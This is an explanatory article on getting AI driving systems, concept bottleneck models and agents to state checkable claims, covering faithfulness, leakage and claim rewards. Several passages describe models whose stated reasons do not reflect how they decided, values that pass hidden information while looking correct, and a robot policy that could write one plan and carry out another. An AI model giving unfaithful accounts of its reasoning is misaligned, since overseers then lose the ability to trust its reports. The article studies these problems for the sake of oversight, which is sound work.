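# Making AI models state checkable claims about the world, not only actions

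## What is a checkable claim about the world, and why ask a model for one?

A checkable claim is a statement by an AI model about its situation, specific enough that someone can mark it true or false against data the model did not write. This ground data may be a map, a person's annotation of a camera image, the internal state of a simulator or a later observation. Systems that act, such as robots and driving software, need to output only actions, but engineers can also build or train them to first state what they detect, what they assume and what they expect an action to cause. Researchers study whether these statements are true and whether they are related to what the system then does.

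Suppose a car is approaching a junction at 30 km/h. The light is red and the stop line is 18 m ahead, but a cyclist waiting just short of the line leaves the car 15 m of free road. One driving system takes the camera images and outputs only a path, a series of points that stops the car after 13 m. Another outputs the same path but first writes "red light, stop line 18 m ahead, free distance 15 m".

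A reviewer of the path-only system can measure whether the path crosses the line or touches the cyclist, and can compare it with what a human driver did. She cannot tell whether the car stopped for the light, for the cyclist, or because most cars in its training data slowed down at that spot. The reason will matter on a night when the cyclist is not there. With the other system, she can also check the stated colour against the signal's log, the 18 m against a map, and the 15 m against the cyclist's annotated position. She still cannot be sure that the path came from the statement.

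### Detections, assumptions and predictions

A state estimate is a claim about how things are now, such as "the light is red" or a report of a detected object. Checking it requires data from the same instant and a fixed meaning for the claim. *Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments* (Sauer, Savinov and Geiger, 2018) describes a driver for a simulated city that relies on six stated facts, including whether there is a red light and the distance to the vehicle ahead. The distance ranges from 0 to 50 m, and is also set to 50 when there is no car in the zone ahead. The red-light indicator is true only when the light is inside a defined area in front of the car. Without such conventions, two reviewers could reasonably mark the same claim differently.

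An assumption is a condition that a plan relies on but the system has not observed, such as that the cyclist will not roll backwards or that cross traffic will obey its signal. The next few seconds of sensor log can show whether an assumption about one junction was true. Checking a general assumption, such as "pedestrians cross at crosswalks", takes records from many junctions. Even if that assumption is true nearly everywhere, a vehicle that relies on it can kill someone who crosses elsewhere.

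A predicted consequence, or transition prediction, is a claim about what will be true after a given action, such as "braking now will leave the car 2 m behind the cyclist". If the car brakes, the prediction can be compared with what happens a moment later. A claim about an action the car didn't take, such as "swerving left would have hit the van", can't be checked by observation. Checking it requires a simulator, and the result depends on how accurate the simulator is.

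A fatal crash illustrates all of these. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US transport accident investigator, used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her and where it had expected her to go. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. Using lidar, which measures distance with laser light, it then labelled her "other", then "vehicle", switched between the two several times, and then labelled her "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software discarded her tracking history, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. The wrong detections and predictions rested on an assumption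 in the design, which made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's timeline lists the classifications and predicted paths but not this assumption, which is known from the investigators' account of the design.

### Policies, beliefs and world models

The part of a system that chooses actions is its policy. In the simplest driving system, the policy is a function from camera images to a path. But images show only part of what is there, which researchers call partial observability. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a framework for training agents that see and act over many turns, describes this in standard form. The world is in a state *s*, the agent receives an observation that is a partial view of *s*, it acts, and the world moves to a new state with probability P(*s′* | *s*, action). If a parked van at the junction hides a child, the child is part of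 the state but missing from the observation.

An agent in this position should hold a belief state: the probabilities it should give to the possible states of the world, given all it has observed. Bayes' rule updates them after each action and observation:

new belief in *s′* ∝ P(observation | *s′*) × Σ P(*s′* | *s*, action) × old belief in *s*, summing over *s*

Suppose red and green are equally likely beforehand, and that in low sun the camera software reports red for 90% of red lights and 10% of green ones. After one report of red, the belief in red is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. The written claim "red light" omits the remaining 10% chance of green, which is one way a claim can contain less information than the belief behind it.

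A world model is the part of a system that represents the state of its surroundings and predicts how they change. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires it to cover hidden state and the effects of actions, so a program that only generates a plausible continuation of a video does not qualify. A world model may be a set of explicit objects and rules, or numbers inside a neural network that nobody can read directly. Asking for claims is one way to reveal some of its contents.

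Many recent systems state things in ordinary language. A chain of thought, for example, is text that a model writes before its answer or action. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and text and produces actions, often after writing a chain of thought. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) separates end-to-end VLAs, in which one network does everything, from dual-system designs, in which a language model gives high-level guidance to a faster driving module. Engineers can check the guidance in a dual-system design by intercepting it before it reaches the driving module. In an end-to-end VLA, the text and the driving path may both come from the same hidden computation.

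### What does not count

A chain of thought may contain checkable claims, but much of it is free-form rationale. A reader may be persuaded by "Slowing down because the junction looks busy", but nobody has specified what would make "busy" false.

Explanations written after an action have a different weakness, which is that they cannot have caused it, however accurate they are. An explanation produced before a car brakes could have caused the braking, though it need not have. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018) separates rationalizations, which justify a car's behaviour after the fact, from introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state.

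Researchers can also read information from a model's activations, the numbers that pass through a network as it runs. They usually train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover something like the colour of the light. Ground data can show whether the reading is correct. But the model has not stated anything, and its activations can encode the colour even when that information does not affect the model's actions.

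These cases lack faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason reflects the process that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. A text generator trained on human explanations will tend to produce plausible ones, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against trusting a design because its makers call it "inherently interpretable", a claim they think needs testing like any other. They want faithfulness measured by degree, since an explanation simplifies the process it describes and a counterexample will nearly always turn up.

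### Right, used, helps

*Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which a language model wrote fact sheets for a driving planner, gives three tests for a stated fact. A claim is *right* if it agrees with the ground data within a set tolerance. In this experiment, a category such as a traffic light's colour must match, and a free distance must be within 2 m. A claim is *used* if it changes what the car does. The natural way to test this is to alter that claim, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the path changes. Using a claim *helps* if driving improves compared with controls, such as facts taken from another scene. The controls matter because a car that brakes more often for any reason may have fewer collisions.

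At the junction, a claim can have some of these properties without the others. The system may correctly write "red light" while its path depends only on the cyclist. If the text were changed to "green light", the car would still stop in the same place, so the claim is right but unused. The system may also write "free distance 9 m" when the true distance is 15 m, and the car stops after 7 m because of this wrong claim. The error may even help if the planner tends to brake too late. Finally, a correct claim may cause the planner to discard a path, but bring no benefit because the path it chooses instead is no safer and less comfortable.

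Training a network to state facts about cyclists may improve the internal features it also uses to steer, even if the written words have no effect when it chooses an action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose. In its example, a fallen tree blocks the lane, and a car changes lanes and gives the tree as its reason. If that reason is faithful, the car should drive straight on once the tree is removed from the image.

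Checking claims against maps therefore cannot establish that they are faithful. More generally, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out using human-provided correct answers to measure faithfulness, because a faithful account of a mistaken decision has to contain the mistake. If the car runs the light because its software took red for green, "green light" is a faithful claim even though it is false. The reviewer learns more from that claim than from a true one that played no part in the decision.

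### Modular and end-to-end driving

Self-driving software once routinely produced checkable claims. In the classic pipeline, a perception module detects objects, a prediction module forecasts their movement, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module turns it into steering and braking. Stanley, the car that won a 2005 desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, had around thirty software modules (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*). Such modules mostly pass one another claims, such as "there is a car of this size at this position". After a failure, engineers can trace the claims back to the module that produced the first false one.

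The format also limits the information available to later modules. If perception reduces each moving object to a labelled box, planning cannot recover anything the box leaves out, and often the uncertainty of the detection is lost too. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a ball rolling into the road. In a residential street, a child may follow it and the car should slow down. On a motorway, sudden braking may be the greater danger. To handle both situations, the perception engineers must have included "ball" among the detectable objects and the control engineers must have weighted it differently for each setting, and they must anticipate many other cases like this.

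End-to-end learning replaces the pipeline with one network, which learns to drive from sensor data, usually by imitating people. Engineers don't have to decide in advance what information one stage should pass to the next. At night, such a network could learn to respond to a hidden car's headlights reflected off other objects, which a list of object positions would leave out. But because the network has few or no intermediate outputs, engineers find it hard to tell why the car did what it did.

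There was an early attempt to have both. Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015), in *DeepDriving*, trained a network to output 13 numbers about the road, including the car's angle to it and the distances to lane markings and to cars ahead. A short hand-written controller did the rest. Its steering rule was

steering = C × (angle − distance to lane centre / road width)

where C is a coefficient that varies with driving conditions. Anyone could compare the 13 numbers with the video game in which the car drove, and the comparison showed that distances to other cars were reliable up to about 30 m and noisier beyond. Because the controller saw only these numbers and the car's speed, the question of use was largely settled by construction, as it is in concept bottleneck models, which route every decision through named concepts.

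The old distinction has since blurred. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many systems now called end-to-end still produce detected objects, maps or occupancy grids, but train the components together to improve the final plan. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a deployed system that combines the two approaches. Its components exchange learned numerical representations that people cannot read, but the model also produces explicit objects, attributes and road elements, which Waymo uses to validate the driving, run simulations and give feedback in training. In August 2026, Waymo's vice president of onboard software was still warning of the risks of single end-to-end systems in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo competes with companies that build such systems,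 so it has a commercial interest in this argument. Its design also leaves it partly unclear whether the system uses the objects it lists when planning. Because the components also exchange unreadable representations, a correct list does not show that the chosen path depended on it.

### Motives and costs

The simplest reason to ask a model for claims is that they help people find its faults. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software so that an object keeps its tracking history when its label changes. The logged classifications showed directly that this repair was needed. Audits can also find faults before anyone is hurt. For example, a reviewer can compare thousands of the system's stated distances with a map and learn that it misjudges distances at night.

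Claims can also serve as a training signal. Chen and colleagues suspected that a steering angle, a single number for a whole image, gives a network too little information to learn which parts of the image matter. Wang and colleagues reward an agent for completing the task and, at every turn, for correctly describing the current state and predicting the next one.

Less evidence supports the hope that stated reasoning will help in rare situations. Foutter and colleagues trained a driving model to keep its reasoning consistent with the scene and with its actions, and found it 1.6 times as responsive as a leading model to unusual hazards. However, they made those test scenes by editing images, and although reasoning must be consistent to be faithful, consistency doesn't prove that it is.

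The most familiar drawback of asking for checkable claims is the need for labels. Chen and colleagues could take the true values for their 484,815 training images straight from the game engine. For real streets, people or expensive mapping equipment must supply these values. Claims also take time to compute. The six-fact system of Sauer and colleagues needed about 50 milliseconds per decision, but a large language model writes its reasoning piece by piece, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that response times can be long and unpredictable. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls vision-language models too slow for real-time control. During a half-second delay at 30 km/h, a car travels about 4 m of the 15 m that the claim described.

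The drawback that is hardest to measure is what the format omits. "Red light, stop line 18 m ahead, free distance 15 m" has no field for a ball rolling out from behind a parked van. Every statement can be correct, and the planner can follow them all, while the fact that matters is left out. Jain and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own fact sheet, where a hazard that the sheet does not represent cannot affect which path passes the check.

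## What happens when every decision must pass through named concepts?

Like *DeepDriving*, a concept bottleneck model passes every decision through a short list of named values, but it also learns from data the rule that turns those values into an output. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its standard form. One network, *g*, maps an input *x*, such as an image, to a list of values *c* = *g*(*x*), one for each concept people named in advance. A second network, *f*, maps those values to the output, *y* = *f*(*c*).

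Because *f* never receives the image, anything in the image that affects the output has to pass through the list. If the list contains only "red light" and "pedestrian ahead", the car's action depends on two numbers with familiar names. Those numbers may still encode information about the image beyond these two concepts.

### Training and correcting a bottleneck

Engineers can turn most networks into a bottleneck by resizing one layer to one unit per concept and adding a loss that pulls each unit towards its concept. They need concept annotations for the training examples, but not afterwards. With L_C for the error in the concepts and L_Y for the error in the output, Koh and colleagues compared three training procedures. Independent training fits the two networks separately, and *f* learns from the annotated concepts:

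*g* minimises Σ L_C(*g*(*x*), *c*), and *f* minimises Σ L_Y(*f*(*c*), *y*)

Sequential training fits *g* in the same way, then fits *f* to the predictions of *g*, errors included:

*f* minimises Σ L_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*)

Joint training fits both networks at once:

*f* and *g* minimise Σ [L_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ L_C(*g*(*x*), *c*)]

The weight λ sets how much the concept annotations influence training. As λ approaches zero, that influence disappears, and the model becomes an ordinary network with concept names attached to one of its layers.

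Once the model is trained, a person can replace a predicted concept with its true value and run *f* again. This is called a concept intervention. A radiologist who sees that a bone spur is only an artefact of the X-ray can set "bone spur" to absent and get a new diagnosis. The intervention changes a value in the model, not the patient's condition. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling value can improve the diagnosis, even if treating the swelling would do nothing for the joint.

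### Birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 examples of knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had assessed, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was naming the species in 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The knee error below is a root mean square, roughly the typical distance between the predicted grade and the right one.

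| Training | Knee grade error | Bird species error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck models were as accurate as the ordinary network, and the sequential model needed about a quarter of the data to match it. On the bird task, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. When the researchers gave each species a typical background in training and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test, the ordinary network's error rose to 63%, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. The bottleneck models had learned attributes shared by many species, so each attribute had appeared against many backgrounds.

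Correcting just two knee concepts to their true values also cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird results improved too, but only after corrections to several groups of attributes. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic because their simulated expert never made a mistake and every bird of a species shared one set of labels. Because of the shared labels, a corrected wing colour also gave the model some information about the species.

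One knee model's error, however, rose slightly when Koh and colleagues replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones. They had trained it jointly with λ at only 0.01, and it had learned to rely on information in the predicted values that the true values did not contain.

### Two messages in one number

Suppose a driving bottleneck has a single concept, "red light", for which *g* outputs a probability. In half of the scenes where the light is red, a pedestrian is standing in the road just before the stop line, and the right output is "stop now". In the other half the road is clear, and the right output is "stop at the line". The true value of the concept is 1 in every one of these scenes, so an *f* that receives the true value gets the same input in both cases and is right half the time.

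Joint training can get around this limit. Suppose *g* learns to output 0.91 when there is a pedestrian and 0.97 when there is none. Both values mean "red", so a reviewer who compares them with the signal's log will mark every claim right. But *f* can learn to use 0.94 as a threshold and choose the right output every time. Accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, more than the concept alone allows, because the number also encodes whether there is a pedestrian. Information about the answer that a claim's numerical value carries beyond the claim's stated meaning is called leakage.

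The training loss favors outputting 0.91 and 0.97 instead of 1. Under the usual logarithmic loss, this adds an average of 0.06 per scene, but telling the two kinds of scene apart removes up to 0.69, the loss of an even guess. A larger λ increases the penalty for the difference, but *g* could shrink it to 0.991 against 0.997 and *f* could respond more steeply.

Now the reviewer corrects the light's value in a scene with a pedestrian, replacing 0.91 with the true value, 1. This is above 0.94, so the output changes to "stop at the line", and the car's path now runs through the pedestrian. Her correction is true of the light, but it deletes the only information about the pedestrian. If she does this in every scene, accuracy falls back to 50%.

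In independent training, *f* learns only from zeros and ones, so it isn't trained to treat 0.91 and 0.97 differently. Sequential training is less safe. It doesn't reward *g* for encoding the pedestrian, but if pedestrians often hide part of the signal and lower its score, *f* can still learn to use the difference. A concept's score can also leak information about another concept on the list, which researchers call inter-concept leakage.

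### Measuring the excess

If a model really decides by its concepts, taking concepts away should make it worse. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used this expectation as an early test. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, compare the model with a ceiling instead:

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy possible from the true concepts, 0)

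In the junction example, Λ is 50 percentage points. Kalampalikis and colleagues measured Λ on small pictures of clothing, using eight concepts that were too coarse for the task. "Tops", for instance, covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. A classifier given the true concepts reached 60% accuracy, while an ordinary concept bottleneck reached 91%, so Λ was 31 points. As the researchers replaced the bottleneck's predicted concepts with true ones, its accuracy fell to about the same 60%.

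They then allowed each type of garment to depend only on the concepts that a designer had linked to it. Accuracy dropped to 57% and Λ to zero. Restricting only the links between concepts left a Λ of up to 30 points.

This measure misses leakage below the ceiling. On the full list of 112 bird attributes, the true concepts identify every species, so Λ is zero whatever the numbers carry. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a measure that looks at each concept separately:

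leakage of concept *i* = max(0, [I(*ĉᵢ*; *y*) − I(*cᵢ*; *y*)] / H(*y*))

Here *ĉᵢ* is the predicted value and *cᵢ* is the true value. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(*y*) is the total uncertainty about the answer. At the junction, the true concept gives 0 bits of information about the answer, the predicted value gives 1 bit, and the total uncertainty is 1 bit, so the leakage is 1, or complete.

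### Train it away or make room for it

Moreau and colleagues treat leakage as a failure of faithfulness, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. If "athletic performance" has one typical value for articles about food and another for articles about technology, an explanation that cites athletic performance does not describe how the model decided. They saw this pattern early in training, in a model that sorted news articles with pictures into four categories.

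Their remedy adds a leakage penalty to the training loss. They also replace the simple output layer with one that learns a curve for each concept, because training with too rigid a layer pushes *g* to encode extra information in the values. On the news articles, leakage was 0.005, compared with 0.377 for a competing method. Accuracy was 97.7%, compared with 98.5% for a network without a bottleneck. Of four methods, only theirs kept improving as the researchers corrected more concepts.

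The loss in performance depends on the task. On three sets of news and encyclopedia texts, the method stayed within a point of the unrestricted network, but on 15 bird species it fell 10 to 12 points short. The ground data also has a weakness. A language model proposed the concepts for the news articles, and two other models scored how well each article matched them. The penalty therefore keeps the values for a concept such as "athletic performance" close to model-generated scores, which may be wrong.

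Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, thinks the goal of removing all leakage is mistaken. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If a list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a strict bottleneck will have trouble recognising reptiles, however well it predicts everything else. Someone who wants an accurate model must then let the missing information through somehow. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The extra information must cover what the concepts omit, and each concept's own information must stay in the part of the model that a correction changes. To encourage this, he adds a loss for the output after every concept has been corrected:

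L_int = average of L_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*) with all concepts set to their true values), *y*)

He tested this on the birds with only 22 of the 112 attributes. His model also had 500 unnamed values, which left ample room for leakage. It reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck, and predicted the named concepts about as well as that bottleneck did. Corrections improved its accuracy further. When he compared the five heaviest weights for each species in the two models, an average of 4.3 matched, about as many as between two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starts. He argues that, on these measures, it is hard to say in what sense the leaky model is less interpretable.

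The overlap in weights is good evidence that the model uses the named concepts in a normal way. But a reviewer cannot tell from it what the other 500 values contribute, and those values account for a gain of 26 points. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict bottleneck with an incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain its output either. He accepts that leaked information may include misleading shortcuts, such as a bird's background, but considers this a problem of neural networks in general. That does not help someone who chose a bottleneck to rule out such shortcuts.

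The bird result is also weaker evidence about missing concepts than it looks, because much of the strict bottleneck's shortfall came from mispredicting the listed attributes, more than from attributes missing from the list. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple classifier given the true values of 22 attributes, selected by the same procedure, named 84.9% of the birds correctly. A strict bottleneck that had to predict those values reached only 47.9%. The paper's results on animal pictures are clearer evidence that missing concepts limit accuracy. With nine of 85 attributes, a classifier given the true values reached 76.2%, a strict bottleneck reached 68.2%, and a model with extra unnamed values reached 91.8%. Even perfect predictions of those nine attributes could not have supported 91.8% accuracy.

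Both camps have evidence for their positions. Removing leakage lowers accuracy only slightly when the list of concepts is nearly complete, as it seems to be for the news articles. If the list leaves out much of what the task needs, a designer has to choose between a less accurate model and one whose stated concepts explain only part of its output.

### Corrections that do harm

Four months after defending leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026). The paper limits that defence by proving that his two conditions do not make corrections safe. It constructs cases in which the second condition holds exactly and the first very nearly holds, yet correcting a concept raises the expected error by an arbitrarily large amount.

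Suppose low sun at the junction sometimes makes *g* read a red light as green, and an unnamed value *z* records the glare. The output network can learn to compensate by reversing the reading whenever *z* is high, so that "green" with glare means stop. If a safety driver notices the wrong colour and corrects it to "red", *z* stays high, so the network reverses the corrected reading too and the car drives on.

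Training with L_int teaches *f* to handle scenes in which every concept is correct, while ordinary training covers scenes in which none has been corrected. In practice, a person will check only a few concepts, and neither loss covers that. Verghese and colleagues tested this case on the birds, using 80 lists of 50 attributes. They corrected the attributes one at a time, in 512 random orders, and called an order harmful if the average loss ever rose above its starting level. With L_int, correcting all 50 attributes lowered the loss slightly, but 91.2% of the orders were harmful.

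They then added a penalty for any rise in loss when one more concept is corrected:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst rise in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The rises were small even before the new penalty, but they are averages over many photographs, so the error on any one photograph could still be large. Lists that omitted more of the relevant information tended to produce more harm. Even a complete list doesn't fully prevent harm, because correcting one of two related concepts can produce a combination absent from *f*'s training data, such as a bird with black upper wings and white lower ones.

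Marcou and colleagues address the problem of unnamed values that stay the same when a person corrects a concept. Their model learns how the named and unnamed values vary together, so correcting a concept also shifts the related unnamed values. At the junction, changing "green" to "red" could also lower *z*. On the 22-attribute birds, this model reached 68.2% accuracy before any correction and more than 90% after all of them. The result depended on training with corrected concepts. Without that training, and with 500 unnamed values, corrections hardly changed the accuracy. Marcou and colleagues report average accuracy as corrections accumulate, but not how many orders of correction lower accuracy along the way, so it is unclear whether their method solves the problem that Verghese and colleagues found.

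### Bottlenecks added to a finished network

Annotating every training image with concepts is expensive, so many researchers add the bottleneck after training. They freeze the network, learn a projection from its internal activations to a list of concepts, and train a new output layer on top. The concept labels come from a different set of images or from a model that handles both images and text. Researchers have usually judged these post-hoc bottlenecks by their final accuracy.

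Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show why accuracy is a poor test of whether the concepts are meaningful. They replaced the concepts with meaningless random projections and, with enough of them, came close to the accuracy of real post-hoc bottlenecks of the same size. That many random projections preserve most of the information in the original activations, so the output layer can in effect rebuild the original classifier.

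One test of the concepts themselves used artificial images of objects with a known shape, colour and texture, in 36 classes. It compared the learned output layer with a fixed one that applies the correct rule for assigning classes from true concept values. If the model's concept values are right, the fixed layer should do well too.

| Source of the concept labels | Learned output layer | Fixed, correct rule |
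|---|---|---|
| True labels on images from the task | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, a quarter of them randomly changed | 100% | 98% |
| True labels on images of a different kind | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from an object detector | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would give about 3%. Random labelling errors largely cancelled out in training, but consistent ones, such as marking "boat" wherever there is water, did not. The detector's failure is probably an extreme case, because its makers had trained it on natural photographs and the test used geometric shapes on white backgrounds. Still, 85% of the individual concept values in that model were correct, though a model can score well on this measure by rarely reporting any concept, since most concepts are absent from any one image.

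Schmalwasser and colleagues call this a lack of faithfulness, but they measure something closer to whether a claim is right. Unfaithfulness and wrong claims can occur separately. In the leaky junction model, every claim is right, but the number also encodes other information. Many of the claims in these post-hoc models are wrong, and the learned output layer compensates so well that the errors don't show up in the final accuracy.

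### What the design guarantees

A strict bottleneck guarantees that information affects the output only through the listed values. If *f* ignores a value, changing that value has no effect on the output. Models with extra unnamed values lack even this guarantee, since information can reach the output without passing through any named concept.

The guarantee does not cover whether a concept's value measures what its name describes. Changing "red light" from 0.91 to 1 changes what the car does, but this shows only that the car responds to the number, which a reviewer could easily mistake for a response to the light. To find out what the number measures, she can compare scenes where the light is the same but something else differs, and check whether the number changes.

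Rounding each value to 0 or 1 before it reaches *f* gives a stronger guarantee. If all the rounded values are right, two scenes with the same true concepts must produce the same output. To pass on information about the pedestrian, the model would have to give a false value for a listed concept, and a check against ground data would catch it. The same holds for a hand-written rule that reads only the category, and for an agent whose policy reads a belief in a fixed set of words. The strict bottleneck that scored 47.9% on the birds worked this way, and the model with unnamed values scored 20 points higher. With rounding, the car at the junction could not respond to the pedestrian until someone added "pedestrian ahead" to the list.

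## How are agents trained to state what they see and what will happen next?

An agent that writes its claims in ordinary language can mention a pedestrian even if no engineer listed "pedestrian ahead" as a possible claim. But unlike a strict bottleneck, this design doesn't guarantee that the agent's actions depend on its claims, because the network that writes the claims usually still has the image when it chooses an action. Researchers have trained such agents mainly by having them imitate labelled examples and by rewarding claims that turn out to be true.

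### Boxes and sub-steps before a robot moves

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, took the first approach. They started from OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that turned a camera image and an instruction directly into robot arm movements. They trained it to write six things before each movement: a rewording of the task, a plan, the current sub-task, the next motion (such as "move left"), the gripper's position in the image, and a labelled box around each object.

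The dataset had more than 2.5 million steps, too many for people to annotate, so other models produced most of the text. An object detector drew the boxes and a language model wrote the plans. The "next motion" came from the robot's records of what the arm did over the following four time steps. The gripper position and the boxes are state estimates, which a reviewer could compare with an annotated image. The motion line is closer to a preliminary version of the action. Because the arm's model learned to imitate all this text, it also learned any consistent mistakes the detector made.

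In 314 trials per method on a real robot arm, the policy that wrote before acting succeeded 66% of the time with a familiar camera angle and 64% with an unfamiliar one. The same base model, trained on the same demonstrations without any reasoning, succeeded 44% and 30% of the time. A version that wrote only about sub-tasks reached 48% in both settings, so much of the improvement came from the lines describing the scene and the robot. Because the comparison adds the boxes and the motion line together, it doesn't show which of them mattered.

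The text also helped people find and correct errors. When the arm failed to pick up a screwdriver, its boxes showed that it had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver. On three of the hardest tasks, where the policy succeeded 32% of the time, Zawalski and colleagues let a person interrupt each attempt once with a remark. ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning to fit the remark, the arm continued from the new text, and success rose by 48 percentage points. So the text can change what the arm does, but some of the remarks were commands, such as "release the mushroom now!" The experiment does not show that correcting a box alone would redirect the arm. Zawalski and colleagues also warn that the policy could write one plan and carry out another.

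### Rewarding true claims

An agent that practises in a simulator doesn't need a detector's labels, because the simulator already holds the true positions. Wang and colleagues used this in VAGEN. At every turn, their agent writes an observation (the current state), reasoning (what to do), a prediction (the state after it moves) and an answer (the moves). People could grade the first three by hand, as they grade solution steps in process supervision, but the simulator supplies the ground data automatically.

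One of the tasks is Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target and cannot pull it back. Suppose the box is directly above the player, and the target is one row above the box and two columns to its right. The agent receives a picture of this and may make up to three moves. It could write:

- **Observation:** the box is above the player, and the target is above and to the right of the box.
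- **Reasoning:** push the box up into the target's row, then go round to its left side.
- **Prediction:** the player will be to the left of the box, and the box to the left of the target.
- **Answer:** up, left, up.

The simulator makes the moves. The training software then reads the positions before and after, and turns them into sentences such as "box0 is above and at the same column as the player". A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, compares the agent's claims with these sentences and answers yes or no. Wang and colleagues had first tried a model that scores how well a text matches an image, but it was too insensitive to spatial detail. The reward for the claims is

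r = β_s · match(stated current state, true current state) + β_w · match(predicted next state, true next state)

with both weights set to 0.5. Both claims above are true, so they earn 1 point. Using the right format earns another 0.5, and each step without a solution costs 0.1. If the agent had predicted that the player would end up below the box, it would have lost half a point. On the next turn it can move right twice and solve the puzzle, which earns 10 points plus 1 for the box on the target. True claims are therefore a modest bonus beside success.

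In the usual training method, the task rewards are added up at the end of the game and passed back word by word, which makes it hard to connect a false prediction on the first turn with the points it lost. Wang and colleagues first work out an advantage for each turn, meaning how much better it went than expected:

δ_t = r_t + γV_{t+1} − V_t

A_t = δ_t + γλA_{t+1}

Here *r_t* is the turn's total reward, *V* is a second network's estimate of the reward still to come, γ discounts later rewards, and λ sets how much credit passes back from later turns. Suppose γ is 1 and the estimate is 12 before the turn and 11 after it. Ignoring the small step penalty, the reward for the turn above is 1.5, so δ is 0.5. With the false prediction, δ would be 0. The method assigns the turn's advantage to the turn's last word and passes it back through the rest of its text. All four fields still share this signal,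 so a true observation can lose credit because the prediction after it was false.

The reward depends on how well the agent's report matches the true state, including parts the agent cannot observe. If a van hides a child, an agent that reports an empty road loses reward even when everything it could see supported the report. This is one argument for basing rewards on the belief the agent should have held.

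### Where the gains came from

Wang and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on five kinds of task: playing Sokoban, crossing a grid with holes (FrozenLake), finding objects in simulated rooms, moving things with a simulated robot arm, and writing code that redraws a picture. Before training, its average score was 0.21 out of 1.

| What the agent writes before acting | Sokoban | Robot arm | All five tasks |
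|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Free reasoning | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Current state | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Next state | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Both states | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Both, with claim reward and turn-level credit | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

The agents behind the rise from 0.67 to 0.76 earned points for completing the task and for filling in the fields, whether or not the claims in them were true. About half of the rise came from one robot-arm task, putting an apple in a drawer and closing it, where success went from 0 to 0.88. The success rates on the arm's four tasks are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests few test runs. Writing both kinds of claim seems safer than writing only one, since each alone did badly in at least one case. But these averages are weak evidence that writing both is much better than free reasoning in general.

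Only the last step, which raised the score from 0.76 to 0.82, rewarded agents for making true claims, and it also introduced turn-level credit. Wang and colleagues therefore trained agents with each change separately. The claim reward alone consistently improved on the baseline, but coarse credit assignment limited its gains. Turn-level credit alone gave significant gains on some tasks but was unstable where rewards during the game were rare or inaccurate. Combining the two was the most stable. These comparisons track success during training, so they don't show how much of the final 0.06 gain came from each change.

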